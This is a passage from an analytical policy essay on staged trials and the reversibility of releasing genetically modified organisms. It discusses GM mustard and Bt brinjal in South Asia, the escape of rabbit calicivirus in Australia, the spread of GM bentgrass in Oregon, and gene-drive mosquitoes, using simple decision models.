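Regulators have meanwhile approved another nutritional GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) dates its permit for commercial propagation to April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that MASIPAG has called for its immediate suspension, making much the same complaints about risk assessment and monitoring.

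### Information gained during the delay

Breeders and regulators learned useful things in some of the years before 2021. Breeders raised the rice's beta-carotene content and discovered that one event, a particular insertion of the new genes, damaged the plant. Food regulators in several countries assessed the rice and found no safety reason to reject it. None of this required public release, so a government that waited for these results was doing what the theory of passive learning recommends.

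But the information came from laboratories and field plots, only as fast as people could do the work. Wesseler and Zilberman's model assumes that an answer has the same probability of arriving every year, whatever anyone does. In practice, opponents and courts can change that probability. Activists attacked at least one Philippine test field. The 2024 ruling required the agencies to submit proof of safety, but it stopped field testing of Golden Rice as well as commercial growing. The Inquirer's *CA* reports that, when the order still covered all GM organisms, the government's lawyers complained that it hampered the search for "new and valuable information".

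The ban has also delayed evidence that can only come from people growing and eating the rice. PhilRice was already giving it to households at risk of vitamin A deficiency. Over a few years, researchers could have compared vitamin A levels in those households' children with levels in children elsewhere, checked whether families kept eating the rice, and looked for its added genes in neighbouring farmers' seed. The court could have limited planting to the existing sites and required this monitoring while the agencies rewrote their rules.

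## Bt brinjal and GM mustard in South Asia: release to collect evidence

The Philippine judges stopped Golden Rice until regulators could produce more evidence. In October 2022, India's regulator had instead recommended releasing a GM mustard called DMH-11 into the environment and collecting some of the safety evidence afterwards, including evidence about bees.

Mustard flowers mostly fertilise themselves, which makes it hard to cross two varieties on the scale needed to sell hybrid seed. Scientists at the University of Delhi solved this with three bacterial genes. The first, *barnase*, stops one parent from making pollen, so only the other parent can fertilise it. The second, *barstar*, comes from the other parent and cancels this effect, so the hybrid is fertile. The third, *bar*, makes plants tolerant of the herbicide glufosinate, so seed producers can use the herbicide to kill the plants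 they don't want. The hybrid also carries *bar*, so a farmer could spray glufosinate over the growing crop.

### What India approved in 2022

*Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* (2024), the official report of the later Supreme Court of India case, sets out the mustard's history. The regulator, the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC), approved trials at three sites in Rajasthan in 2010, environmental safety studies in 2011 and a further level of trials in 2014. It recommended release in 2017, but changed its mind the next year and asked for more field data. In September 2018 it approved a plan to study honeybees and other pollinators at two sites of up to 5 acres each, in Ludhiana and New Delhi.

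Those studies did not take place. In 2022 the developer asked to be excused from them, and GEAC appointed a committee to consider whether the existing evidence was enough. The committee relied on data from Canada and Australia, where farmers grow canola (a type of rapeseed) with the same added proteins. Bees there do not discriminate between GM canola and other canola. The committee recommended releasing the mustard.

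GEAC agreed to the release of GM mustard on 18 October 2022, but still required the bee studies. According to minutes quoted in a news report on the site of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, GEAC recommended release for "seed production and testing" before any commercial release. The developer would study the effect on pollinators after release, "within two years", under the supervision of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. GEAC said the studies would provide evidence from Indian conditions and serve as a precaution. The government accepted the recommendation a week later.

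The approval allowed much more than a bee study needs, though it did not yet permit the sale of seed to farmers. *SC to take up GM mustard case challenging Centre's nod* (Mishra, 2025) reports that it also covered the parent lines, so breeders could use them to develop new hybrids. The court report lists several of the conditions, and none of those limits the area sown.

The conditions limited the approval to four years, renewable two years at a time, and set up a monitoring committee with two outside experts to visit the growing sites. They required labels on seed packets and banned farmers from using any herbicide formulation on the crop "under any situation". GEAC could revoke the approval if the mustard harmed health or the environment, if new information showed it was harmful, or if the developer broke a condition.

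Some of these steps would have been easy to undo. Researchers can plough in a plot before it flowers, and a seed producer can destroy its stock. Farmers also have a reason to buy fresh hybrid seed each year, because saved seed gives uneven crops in which some plants make no pollen. Cancelling the permit would therefore remove most of the crop within a few seasons. It would not remove genes that pollen had already carried into other mustard, and every new hybrid bred from the parent lines would add to the seed that officials had to find. An expert committee appointed by the Supreme Court in 2012 doubted that any testing could rule out escape from field trials. It had also learned that India could not keep GM and ordinary produce apart during collection and storage, the same failure that let StarLink maize into American food.

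### A split court

Opponents challenged the approval in the Supreme Court, where cases about GM crops had been running since 2004. The Court ordered the government to maintain the status quo while it heard the challenge. On 23 July 2024, the two judges hearing the case reached opposite decisions on the approval.

Justice B.V. Nagarathna found the approval unlawful and quashed it. She pointed out that GEAC had asked for field studies of bees in 2018, then approved release in 2022 without them and without explaining the change. It had not determined whether DMH-11 was a herbicide-tolerant crop, or what risks would follow if it was. Nobody from the health ministry or the medical research council attended the decisive meeting, and the government did not consult the mustard-growing states. In her view, the approval breached the precautionary principle and the constitutional right to a healthy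 environment.

She also objected to the reliance on foreign evidence. "Only foreign research studies available globally have been used to make recommendations," she wrote, as quoted by Bar and Bench. India is a centre of diversity for mustard, with an unusual range of local types, and she thought the GM crop might endanger them. She wanted long-term health studies, including some across generations, before any release.

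Justice Sanjay Karol upheld the approval, holding that a court should examine how experts reached a decision and not whether they were right. GEAC had consulted two government departments as well as its committee, and he found its decision reasoned and independent. He argued that researchers can learn how a plant behaves in the field only by growing it there, so conditional field testing was a form of precaution. According to The Week's *SC gives split verdict on Centre's conditional approval for GM mustard release* (2024), he ordered that the trials continue under strict monitoring and allowed for a review after "any adverse change in circumstances".

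The two judges were partly describing different things. Karol wrote of an approval "for conducting trials", while Nagarathna wrote of an environmental release. The minutes support both readings because they authorise testing and seed production together. A few supervised plots would have been a small first step, but producing seed and breeding new hybrids for a crop grown across northern India could have become a large one before the bee results arrived.

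One of Nagarathna's best objections was to the herbicide condition. She asked how anyone would stop farmers from spraying a crop that survives the spray, and found no answer in the approval. The worry was realistic, because Indian farmers were already growing unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton. The condition would also have made the trials less informative. In Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, the harm to wildlife came from how farmers sprayed the GM crops, and even long trials of unsprayed mustard would not show whether spraying it causes similar harm.

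Her demand for studies across generations is harder to defend as a condition for a small trial. Laboratories can feed mustard to animals without releasing it, so it makes sense to do feeding studies first. But she did not say how much evidence would be enough. She also argued that the possible harm was so serious and irreversible that no safeguard could adequately balance it. By that reasoning, the probability of harm hardly matters, and no trial result could justify the next step.

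Karol was right that greenhouse tests cannot settle every question. Five members of the Court's expert committee wanted a moratorium on field trials of insect-resistant food crops, and the sixth, Rajendra Paroda, wanted all trials to continue, but all six agreed that nobody can reproduce India's range of growing conditions in a greenhouse. Karol's evidence that the trials were safe is weaker. He noted that the opponents could not name one case of damage, although 91 field operations with GM crops had been under way at one point in 2007. That is reassuring only if the people running those trials were looking for the relevant kinds of damage and had a good chance of finding them. He also relied on the lack of reported problems with the mustard, which had been planted at six of its eight sanctioned sites. A few plots over a short period could reveal an obvious failure, but not a moderate effect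 on bees or a gene that had escaped.

### Could smaller trials have answered the bee question?

The Court's expert committee had proposed that researchers testing GM crops begin with the tests that need the least exposure to the environment, and run each one at the lowest exposure that will work. This is close to the EU's step-by-step principle. It is also a useful standard for the pollinator studies, because different questions about the effect on bees need different amounts of release.

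Researchers can test in a laboratory whether GM mustard pollen is toxic to bees. They can grow the mustard under containment, feed its pollen to adult bees and larvae, and compare them with bees fed ordinary mustard pollen. To see whether bees visit the flowers normally and whether their colonies thrive, researchers can put hives inside netted enclosures with flowering plants. The net keeps the bees on the crop, so their exposure is high, and keeps most pollen from being carried away. But confined colonies behave abnormally after a while, so these trials must be short.

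Open plots let bees forage normally but reduce their exposure to GM mustard. Honeybees can forage several kilometres from the hive, and a 5-acre plot is only about 140 metres across. A colony beside it would probably collect much of its food elsewhere, especially when other mustard was in flower. Farmers would have to grow a lot of GM mustard before researchers could learn what happens when it fills the landscape, including any loss of wild flowers caused by herbicide use.

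The study that GEAC approved in 2018 could therefore have been done without the 2022 release. It would still have been a release in the economic sense, since living plants would have flowered outdoors, but only on 10 acres in total, at two research institutions. GEAC could have run it first and decided on seed production later.

The two-site study might also have been too small to detect much. If GM mustard has no effect, and each site's GM plot is equally likely to have more or fewer bees than the ordinary plot, there is a one-in-four chance that both GM plots will have fewer. With eight sites, the chance that all eight will have fewer is one in 256. Measuring colonies also requires a large sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the sizes of healthy colonies typically differ from the average by 25 per cent. Researchers using the usual statistical test would then need about 11 colonies on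 each type of mustard for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent loss, and about 98 for a 10 per cent loss. Colonies at one site share weather and disease, so many hives in two places would not be enough. The British trials used many farms for a similar reason.

A better plan would have started with feeding tests and netted trials, then moved to paired plots at perhaps a dozen research stations, and delayed seed production until the results were in. There was time for this, because it would have taken a few seasons and GEAC approved the first bee study four years before it recommended release.

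Such a plan should take the foreign evidence into account. If bees have fed for years on canola with the same proteins, severe toxicity is unlikely. But much of the evidence concerns the western honeybee, while India also has native honeybees and many wild pollinators. Nagarathna was right to want Indian studies, though she went too far if she meant that foreign ones have no value.

### A permit that ran down in court

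Both judges told the government to consult the states, experts and farmers' representatives and develop a national policy on GM crops. The deadline was four months, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court to begin hearing on GM mustard release in April*. The mustard question went to a larger bench. In March 2025, three judges set aside two days in April for the hearing. The attorney general told them that talks were under way at the highest level of government and that it was "difficult to find a solution", according to Hindustan Times' *SC bench to hear pleas against commercial cultivation of GM mustard*.

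The Court had still not settled the matter on 12 October 2026, when lawyers for the activist Aruna Rodrigues asked it to hear a related complaint. Amar Ujala's *जीएम फसलों से पारंपरिक किस्मों को नुकसान* (2026), a Hindi news report, describes her claim that officials defied the 2024 ruling by releasing new crops before there was a national policy. Her examples include two gene-edited rice varieties released in May 2025 and herbicide-tolerant basmati rice. The basmati is a weak example because, by her own account, it was released in May 2024, two months before the ruling. Its breeders also describe it as non-GM because they produced the tolerance by mutation. India therefore faces the same difficulty as the EU, because its rules depend on how breeders made a plant.

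The mustard's four-year approval expires on 25 October 2026 unless GEAC renews it. The two years allowed for the bee studies ended in October 2024. Litigation has taken up most of the four years, so GEAC will have little new evidence if it considers renewal.

### Brinjal: India stops, Bangladesh starts

India had already faced a similar choice over brinjal, the South Asian name for aubergine. The fruit and shoot borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the plant, can ruin much of a crop, and some farmers spray insecticide dozens of times a season. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed a Bt brinjal that makes a toxin against the borer, and GEAC cleared it for commercial cultivation in October 2009. After public meetings around the country, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed a moratorium in February 2010 until independent studies satisfied both scientists and the public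 that the crop was safe.

Some of the doubts were well founded. According to the Supreme Court of India's report, the expert committee found toxicity results in the Bt brinjal files that were not clearly reported. It also cited a review by the ecologist David Andow, who thought GEAC had assessed the environmental risks too narrowly, and noted that no country had commercially introduced a GM food crop in the region where the crop originated. Researchers could have addressed the first two problems without releasing the crop. But the moratorium came with no programme of studies and no date for a new decision, so nothing ensured that anyone would collect the missing information in the meantime.

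Bangladesh approved the same technology in October 2013. Officials gave seedlings of four Bt varieties to 20 farmers early in 2014. The number of growers rose to 108 the next year, 250 the year after, and over 27,000 by 2018. The first release was tiny, and the government could have ended it by collecting the plants, but it revealed little. The national agricultural research institute considered the first season a success, while the campaign group UBINIG reported that many of the plots had failed. With only 20 farmers in different regions and no randomly chosen comparison group, no one could tell whether poor results came from the Bt gene, the variety, disease or bad management.

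Much better evidence came from a randomised trial by Akhter Ahmed and colleagues, published in 2021. They assigned half of 200 villages in north-western Bangladesh to Bt brinjal and half to the same variety without the gene. About 1,200 farmers each grew a plot of roughly 0.04 hectares in the 2017–18 season. Both groups received training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the Bt gene fairly well. Yields were 51 per cent higher in the Bt villages, and farmers there sprayed less often and used roughly two-fifths less pesticide. Bt growers who already had symptoms consistent with pesticide poisoning reported fewer of them.

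The yield gain in the randomised trial may not be the same size everywhere. A later survey of growers in five districts by Anthony Shelton and colleagues found yields about 20 per cent higher with Bt brinjal. Farmers in the survey had chosen their own varieties, so it isolates the crop's effect less well than the trial, but it is closer to the decision most farmers face. Both studies had links to organisations that supported the crop's introduction, though this is less of a concern for the trial because it assigned seed at random.

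The randomised trial also measured mainly the reversible benefits. It ran for one season and was not designed to detect genes moving into local brinjal. It could not guide the early expansion because thousands of farmers were already growing the crop by then.

Researchers have tested borers from several parts of Bangladesh and found them still susceptible to the toxin. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the crop will keep working, because Bt brinjal relies on a single toxin and the borer eats little besides brinjal. In 2018 perhaps one brinjal grower in six had the Bt crop, so the remaining fields acted as a large refuge for susceptible borers, as ordinary maize does around a Bt test plot. The crop's durability would be seriously tested only if Bt brinjal replaced most ordinary brinjal.

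### Waiting for a neighbour

India could learn from Bangladesh without planting anything. That is valuable, but it also gives each country a reason to let the other go first. The two-period example from the start of this account shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose two countries face the same decision, only release reveals the truth, and each country learns whatever the other does.

| What a country does in the first period | Neighbour releases or runs a good trial | Neighbour waits |
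|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7 | 1 |
| Full release, irreversible | 2 | 2 |
| Good trial at one-tenth scale | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If full release is the only way to learn, each country would much rather wait while its neighbour acts, which is worth 7, than act itself, which is worth 2. But if both wait, each gets 1. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbour acts. Waiting is then worth 1 + 6*p*, which equals the value of acting when *p* is one-sixth. If each country acts with that probability, neither acts in the first period about 69 per cent of the time.

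A good small trial almost removes the problem of countries waiting for each other. Running one leaves a country only 0.5 worse off than watching its neighbour do so, so waiting is better only if the neighbour is more than eleven-twelfths likely to act. If both countries act with that probability, the chance that neither runs a trial is below 1 per cent. Small, informative trials therefore limit the damage and also give countries less reason to wait. Economists who study joint experimentation, including Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris, have found more generally that people experiment too little when others can use the results for free.

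The table assumes that evidence transfers perfectly. If the neighbour is certain to run a trial, but the result applies at home only with probability *t*, waiting is worth 1 + 6*t*, provided the country can tell whether the result applies. A good trial at home is then better unless *t* exceeds eleven-twelfths. So even fairly good foreign evidence may not justify skipping a small domestic trial, though it is a strong reason to skip a large and irreversible one.

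Bt brinjal would probably reduce pest damage and spraying in India, as it did in Bangladesh, because the borer and the toxin are the same. An increase in profits is less certain, because Indian farmers grow other varieties, pay different prices and may already control the pest better or worse. Effects on wild and local brinjal depend on which plants grow near the fields and whether they flower at the same time as the crop, so Bangladesh's experience gives little information about them in India. Researchers in Bangladesh have also studied these effects less closely than yields.

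In the mustard case, Nagarathna took a stricter view, writing that conclusions about safety and ecological impact "cannot be transplanted from research conducted in a foreign context". If so, India gains nothing by waiting for its neighbours' results and needs its own field trials. Yet the brinjal moratorium and the dispute over mustard have delayed much of that work.

A country that doesn't release a crop is still partly exposed to its neighbour's release. Resistant borers could cross the border between India and Bangladesh, and people can carry seed across it. In 2019 Indian officials found farmers in the northern state of Haryana growing Bt brinjal illegally. The fields weren't part of a trial, and nobody was monitoring them.

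## Rabbit virus and creeping bentgrass: trials that escaped

The farmers in Haryana grew Bt brinjal without any trial. A virus that kills rabbits escaped in Australia, and a grass for golf courses escaped in Oregon, both from trials that had official containment plans.

Australia has had wild European rabbits since 1859, when settlers introduced them for hunting. They compete with sheep for pasture and stop native plants from growing back. Scientists introduced the myxoma virus in 1951 to control them. It worked very well at first but became less effective as the virus and the rabbits evolved. In 1984 a new illness, rabbit haemorrhagic disease, appeared in China among rabbits imported from Germany. It killed 140 million domestic rabbits there in less than a year, according to the review *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease (RHD) and rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV)*. Australia's conservation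 ministers agreed in 1989 to find out whether the disease could control wild rabbits.

### From a secure laboratory to Wardang Island

*Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas 1998) reports that in 1991 researchers brought the virus into a high-security laboratory and inoculated 33 species other than rabbits, from koalas and kiwis to sheep and hares. They found no infection in any of them. The virus killed 98 per cent of the adult rabbits exposed to it, including captured wild ones.

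These tests could not show how the virus would spread among wild rabbits living in warrens, so in March 1995 researchers began trials in quarantine compounds on Wardang Island, about 4 kilometres off the coast of South Australia. This was a small first step, but such a trial stays small only while its containment works. O'Brien and Thomas note that a biological control agent is cheap because it reproduces and establishes itself, and that these same traits make it unmanageable and its release irreversible.

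Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) connects the escape with an experiment that began on 13 September 1995. Warm weather a few days later brought out more insects, and light westerly winds were blowing towards the mainland. Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, give the dates of what followed:

- 23 September: the virus began to spread between pens.
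- About 1 October: it reached the mainland.
- 12 October: searchers found the first mainland rabbit confirmed to have died of it.
- By 22 October, and possibly by 12 or 13 October: it reached two places more than 300 kilometres from the island.

The authorities therefore had no confirmed mainland case until about 11 days after the virus arrived, and by then it may already have spread hundreds of kilometres. Their plan for an escape, Operation Garter, failed, as Effler (2015) describes in *Australia's War against Rabbits*. According to Carman and colleagues in *Viral haemorrhagic disease of rabbits and human health*, they soon gave up on eradication because of the size of the area and the likely cost. By October 1996 the virus had spread across the country.

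Nobody has proved how the virus crossed the water from Wardang Island, but flies are the most likely carriers. Later experiments found that the virus can survive in flies for up to nine days, and that a fly's droppings can contain enough of it to infect a rabbit. The general danger was already known. O'Brien and Thomas cite a 1991 German experiment on transmission by flies and a 1994 Australian report that identified fleas and mosquitoes as carriers. Laboratory work had therefore revealed the weakness in the containment, which was that the sea was a much better barrier against rabbits than against insects. It had not shown how far or how fast insects could carry the virus.

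Insect-proof pens would have been safer, but they would have kept out the insects that are the main carriers of the virus between distant groups of rabbits. The island trials showed that the virus could pass from one warren to another, but researchers learned how it moves across a continent only because it escaped.

### Approval after the escape

The government continued its assessment as if the decision were still open. It invited public comments and received 472, of which 78 per cent supported release and 9 per cent opposed it. It also commissioned a study of people exposed to the virus, which found no antibodies to it in their blood and no extra illness. In September 1996 the responsible ministers unanimously approved the virus. Official releases began the next month and eventually took place at more than 700 sites.

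By then a refusal could not have removed the virus from Australia, so ministers were deciding only whether to spread it faster and to new places. The term I in the beet model now covered only the extra lasting damage from the official releases, because the rest would happen anyway. A proposal that might have failed a cost-benefit test in early 1995 could therefore pass in 1996 without any new evidence that the virus was safe.

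### How well the tests predicted the results

Rabbit numbers fell by about 60 per cent nationally. *The Initial Impact of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease on European Rabbit Populations* (Mutze, Cooke and Alexander, 1998) reports a fall of 95 per cent in a single month at a dry site in the Flinders Ranges. Numbers changed little in some other places. *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) reports widely varied early results in Queensland, including an 81 per cent increase in rabbit density. *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* summarises longer monitoring, which found average reductions of 67 per cent in drier areas and 28 per cent in wetter ones.

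The laboratory's 98 per cent kill rate could not have predicted that pattern. A harmless relative of the virus partly explains it. This relative already circulated among Australian rabbits, mostly in cooler and wetter areas, and gave them partial immunity for a time. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Cooke, Springer and colleagues, 2017) reports heavy mortality on Macquarie Island, which is cold and wet but apparently lacked the harmless virus. This points to immunity rather than climate as the cause.

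There is less evidence about the rest of the ecosystem. In the Flinders Ranges, seedlings of several native shrubs and trees survived where rabbits had previously eaten them. In the Coorong, a coastal area, sheoak trees showed no sign of regenerating after more than a year with few rabbits. Many people had feared that predators would turn to native animals when rabbits became scarce. Feral cats declined at two sites, and wedge-tailed eagles bred successfully at one or more. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few places over about two years.

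Wild rabbits have since evolved some resistance, as they did to myxoma. Peter Elsworth and colleagues reported in 2012 that some populations had become harder to infect with low doses of the original strain, and later linked this resistance to greater virulence in the virus. Experience with myxoma had suggested that resistance would evolve, but no short trial could have shown how quickly.

O'Brien and Thomas concluded that researchers can directly assess every aspect of a control agent's safety before release, but can assess its effectiveness only indirectly. They were right about effectiveness but too confident about safety, because no laboratory can show what foxes will eat when the rabbits are gone. A host-range test also applies only to the strain tested. In May 2015, Hall, Mahar and colleagues identified a distinct variant in an Australian rabbit (*Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease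 Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia*, 2015). It had emerged in Europe, so it did not descend from the Wardang Island virus. But it can infect several species of hare, according to *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia*, whereas the strain tested in the 1990s had not infected the European brown hare.

### New Zealand's refusal

New Zealand had helped assess the virus and could watch its effects in Australia. Its public was much more divided than Australia's, and in July 1997 the government decided not to introduce the virus, but officials discovered it in the country in August. Effler describes an allegation that a farmer smuggled it in from Australia, and reports that other farmers spread it by putting infected rabbits through kitchen blenders.

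An option to wait is worth little if somebody else can end it. In the invented two-period example with passive learning, waiting was worth 7 and immediate irreversible release 2. Let *k* be the chance that someone releases the technology illegally at the start. If an illegal release has the same consequences as an official one, waiting is worth

7(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 7 − 5*k*.

When *k* is 0.9, waiting is worth only 2.5. It is still the better choice, but most of its advantage is gone. If an illegal release is worth 1 instead of 2, because nobody manages or monitors it, waiting is worth 7 − 6*k*, and the regulator does better by releasing the technology itself once *k* exceeds five-sixths.

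Accepting that argument is dangerous, because anyone who wants a technology approved could threaten to release it. Giving in to one threat makes the next more credible. It would usually be better to lower *k*, for example by guarding the border more closely or paying for other ways to control rabbits.

*k* can be high even if almost everyone obeys the law. Suppose 1,000 farmers could get the virus, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for all of them, and that member may have misjudged the risks.

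Australia's release gave New Zealand evidence about the virus without a release of its own, but it also put infected rabbits a short flight from New Zealand's farms, which made smuggling the virus much easier.

### Creeping bentgrass in Oregon

Scotts and Monsanto developed a creeping bentgrass that tolerates the herbicide glyphosate, so that greenkeepers could spray weeds without killing the turf. In 2002 growers planted about 162 hectares of it in central Oregon, partly to build seed stocks for a commercial launch. That was a large first planting for a wind-pollinated perennial with wild relatives nearby. The state had designated a control area of 4,452 hectares around the fields, according to *Long-distance GM pollen movement of creeping bentgrass using modeled wind trajectory analysis* (2007). A circle of that area has a radius of less than 4 kilometres.

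The fields first flowered in the summer of 2003. In *Pollen-Mediated Gene Flow*, Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2005) call this a unique opportunity to measure how far the pollen went. The team, led by scientists from the Environmental Protection Agency, put out unmodified bentgrass plants as sentinels and collected seed from bentgrass already growing in the area. They grew the seed in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and tested the survivors for the added gene. In *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004) found that the pollen had fertilised 75 of 138 sentinels and 29 of 69 resident plants.

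Most of these plants were within about 2 kilometres downwind, but the farthest sentinel was 21 kilometres away. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that this was much further than anyone had previously measured and probably a record for GM pollen. Earlier experiments had used far smaller plots, including one in Oregon with 286 plants. Large fields produce much more pollen, which makes rare long-distance spread likely enough to detect but also makes the planting hard to contain.

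Wind also blew seed out of the fields. In 2006 Jay Reichman and colleagues reported nine GM plants, some well outside the control area, among 20,400 bentgrass samples from uncultivated land. María Zapiola and colleagues found the gene in 62 per cent of the 585 bentgrass plants they tested in 2006, three years after the fields first flowered. The two teams searched different ground, so their proportions are not comparable, but both found the grass persisting without anyone planting it.

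In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a civil penalty of $500,000, the legal maximum. The accidental release of 2003 was one of the reasons, according to a Department of Agriculture announcement cited by the Nature Institute. By 2007 the grass had also escaped from seed fields in Idaho, and in 2010 it appeared across the state line in eastern Oregon. It grows along irrigation canals, where glyphosate had been one of the few herbicides managers could use near water. The managers never chose to grow the grass, but they now bear the irreversible cost of clearing it by other means.

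In 2015 Scotts agreed with the department to help control the grass for ten years and not to sell it. The department deregulated the grass in January 2017 after concluding that it was unlikely to be a plant pest, a narrower legal question than whether it is a nuisance. Deregulation usually allows a plant to be sold, but in this case it ended federal permits for one that had no commercial future and was still growing wild. Local people had to manage the grass because they could not eradicate it.

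### Making releases easier to withdraw

Thomas and Randall (2000), in *Intentional introductions of nonindigenous species*, had proposed a way to deal with releases like these. A regulator that knew every consequence in advance could allow only harmless releases, and one that could perfectly revoke any release could allow them all and withdraw the harmful ones. Real regulators can do neither, and Thomas and Randall think they rely too heavily on predictions, which are expensive and uncertain for complex ecosystems. Their protocol would use both prediction and revocation, though each is imperfect, and would require less evidence beforehand for releases that are easier to undo.

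A developer can then spend money to make its release revocable. Thomas and Randall use a principal-agent model, in which the regulator depends on a developer whose interests differ from its own. A developer that keeps the profits and leaves the damage to others will spend too little on the ability to withdraw its product. The protocol is meant to correct that incentive. In *Evaluating the policy to restrict the potentially invasive black carp (Mylopharyngodon Piceus)*, Thomas and Hanson (2007) later suggested that assurance bonds and refundable deposits might be a reasonable alternative to banning the fish, which protects farmed catfish from parasites.

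An invented example shows why the size of the deposit matters. Suppose a grass developer can raise its chance of being able to withdraw the grass from 20 to 80 per cent by spending $2 million on wider isolation and on removing stray plants. If failure brings a fine of $500,000, the spending saves the developer only 0.6 × $500,000 = $300,000 on average, so it does not spend the money. A deposit forfeited on failure changes its choice only if it exceeds $2 million ÷ 0.6, or about $3.3 million. The main drawback is that a deposit that large could also deter small developers from running useful trials.

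The bentgrass trial would have done badly on every part of this test. The developers knew that the grass was wind-pollinated and had wild relatives, but not how far pollen from such large fields would travel. They could destroy their own fields but not find every stray plant, and the maximum penalty was small. Greater distance might not have solved the problem. *Managing the intentional introduction of nonnative species*, a later principal-agent study of oysters, finds that introducing sterile animals controls the risk of invasion much better than putting fertile ones in relatively isolated places. A sterile bentgrass would have been a better candidate for a large first trial, though a company that sells grass seed would need a way to produce it.

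There was much better evidence on the rabbit virus, at least about which species it could infect. It would have failed on revocability, because nobody could recall it once flies had carried it inland, and a version that could not spread would have been useless for controlling rabbits across a continent. The incentives to contain it were also weak. Schwensow and colleagues call the escape embarrassing for the institutions involved, but it gave many farmers the result they wanted.

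Under Thomas and Randall's approach, a regulator could reasonably have refused the Wardang Island trial until its containment could stop insects from spreading the virus, or allowed the trial only if the evidence already justified releasing the virus across Australia. Requiring a deposit would have made no difference in New Zealand, because people smuggled the virus in without applying for permission.

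## Gene-drive mosquitoes: organisms designed to spread

The rabbit virus and the creeping bentgrass spread despite plans to contain them. A gene-drive mosquito has to spread, because its purpose is to change wild mosquitoes far from the release site. The target is malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*.

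Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, has built drives for *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of the malaria parasite. One drive disrupts the gene *doublesex*. Females with two disrupted copies cannot lay eggs, so the population shrinks as the drive becomes common. In a small laboratory study, the drive wiped out captive populations in eight to 12 generations, and it later worked in large cages in Italy, according to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* Other drives would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit malaria.

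Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito. Cage experiments cannot show whether a release would reduce illness in people, so the first decision to release one will have to rely on models.

### Inheritance under a gene drive

A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. If only one of the two carries a new gene, half of the offspring inherit it on average. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR changes those odds by cutting the ordinary copy. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, and the mosquito then passes the drive to all its offspring. If the copying succeeds with probability P, the share of offspring that inherit the drive is

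P × 1 + (1 − P) × ½ = (1 + P)/2.

When P is 0.9, 95 per cent of the offspring inherit the drive.

This advantage compounds with each generation. Suppose that 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a large, freely mixing population are a new version that neither helps nor harms the insects. Without a drive, that share stays at about 1 per cent. With a drive that has a P of 0.9 and meets no resistance, it rises to 22 per cent after five generations and 99 per cent after ten. Malaria mosquitoes can complete ten generations in about a year.

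A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. Let *f* be the number of offspring that carriers leave, relative to ordinary mosquitoes. A rare drive becomes more common if

*f* × (1 + P) > 1.

An ordinary gene has a P of zero, so it becomes rarer if it harms its carriers at all. A drive with a P of 0.9 can spread even if its carriers leave only 53 per cent as many offspring as other mosquitoes. Such a drive keeps spreading after the releases end, whereas a company that stops selling GM seed can expect most of the crop to disappear.

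### How far a small release could spread

In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) simulated what would happen if a few drive carriers got into a wild population. They modelled drives meant to alter a population rather than shrink it. In their model, the drive always cuts the ordinary gene. The cell then copies the drive with probability P. Otherwise, it repairs the cut imperfectly, leaving a resistant gene that the drive cannot cut. Drive carriers have 10 per cent fewer offspring, while resistance does not reduce the number of offspring.

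They released 15 carriers into a population of 500, with P set at 0.15, 0.5 or 0.9. Laboratories had typically reported values between 0.37 and 0.99. At all three settings, the release permanently altered most of the population on average, through either the drive or the resistant genes it created. When P was 0.5, the drive peaked at about 35 per cent on average before resistant genes displaced it.

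A release of ten organisms nearly guaranteed that the drive would take hold. In mosquitoes, the drive is more likely to die out by chance after a small release, because a few matings produce most of the next generation. By Noble and colleagues' formula, a release of a little over 30 mosquitoes would give the drive the same chance of taking hold as the ten organisms did.

They then split the 500 organisms into five groups of 100. A moderately efficient drive released in one group was almost certain to invade another, even when only one organism migrated between groups every two generations on average. They warned that field trials could send a drive across national borders "even from ostensibly isolated islands".

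The invented staged trial was worth little if either *d*, the chance of detecting harm, or *c*, the chance of containment, was close to zero. For a self-sustaining drive, *c* may be close to zero wherever mosquitoes occasionally travel. If so, with the same numbers, even a trial that detects every harm is worth less than releasing everything at once. This is a poor reason for full release, because the regulator can also keep the drive in the laboratory, but the regulator should demand nearly as much evidence before a small open trial as before full release.

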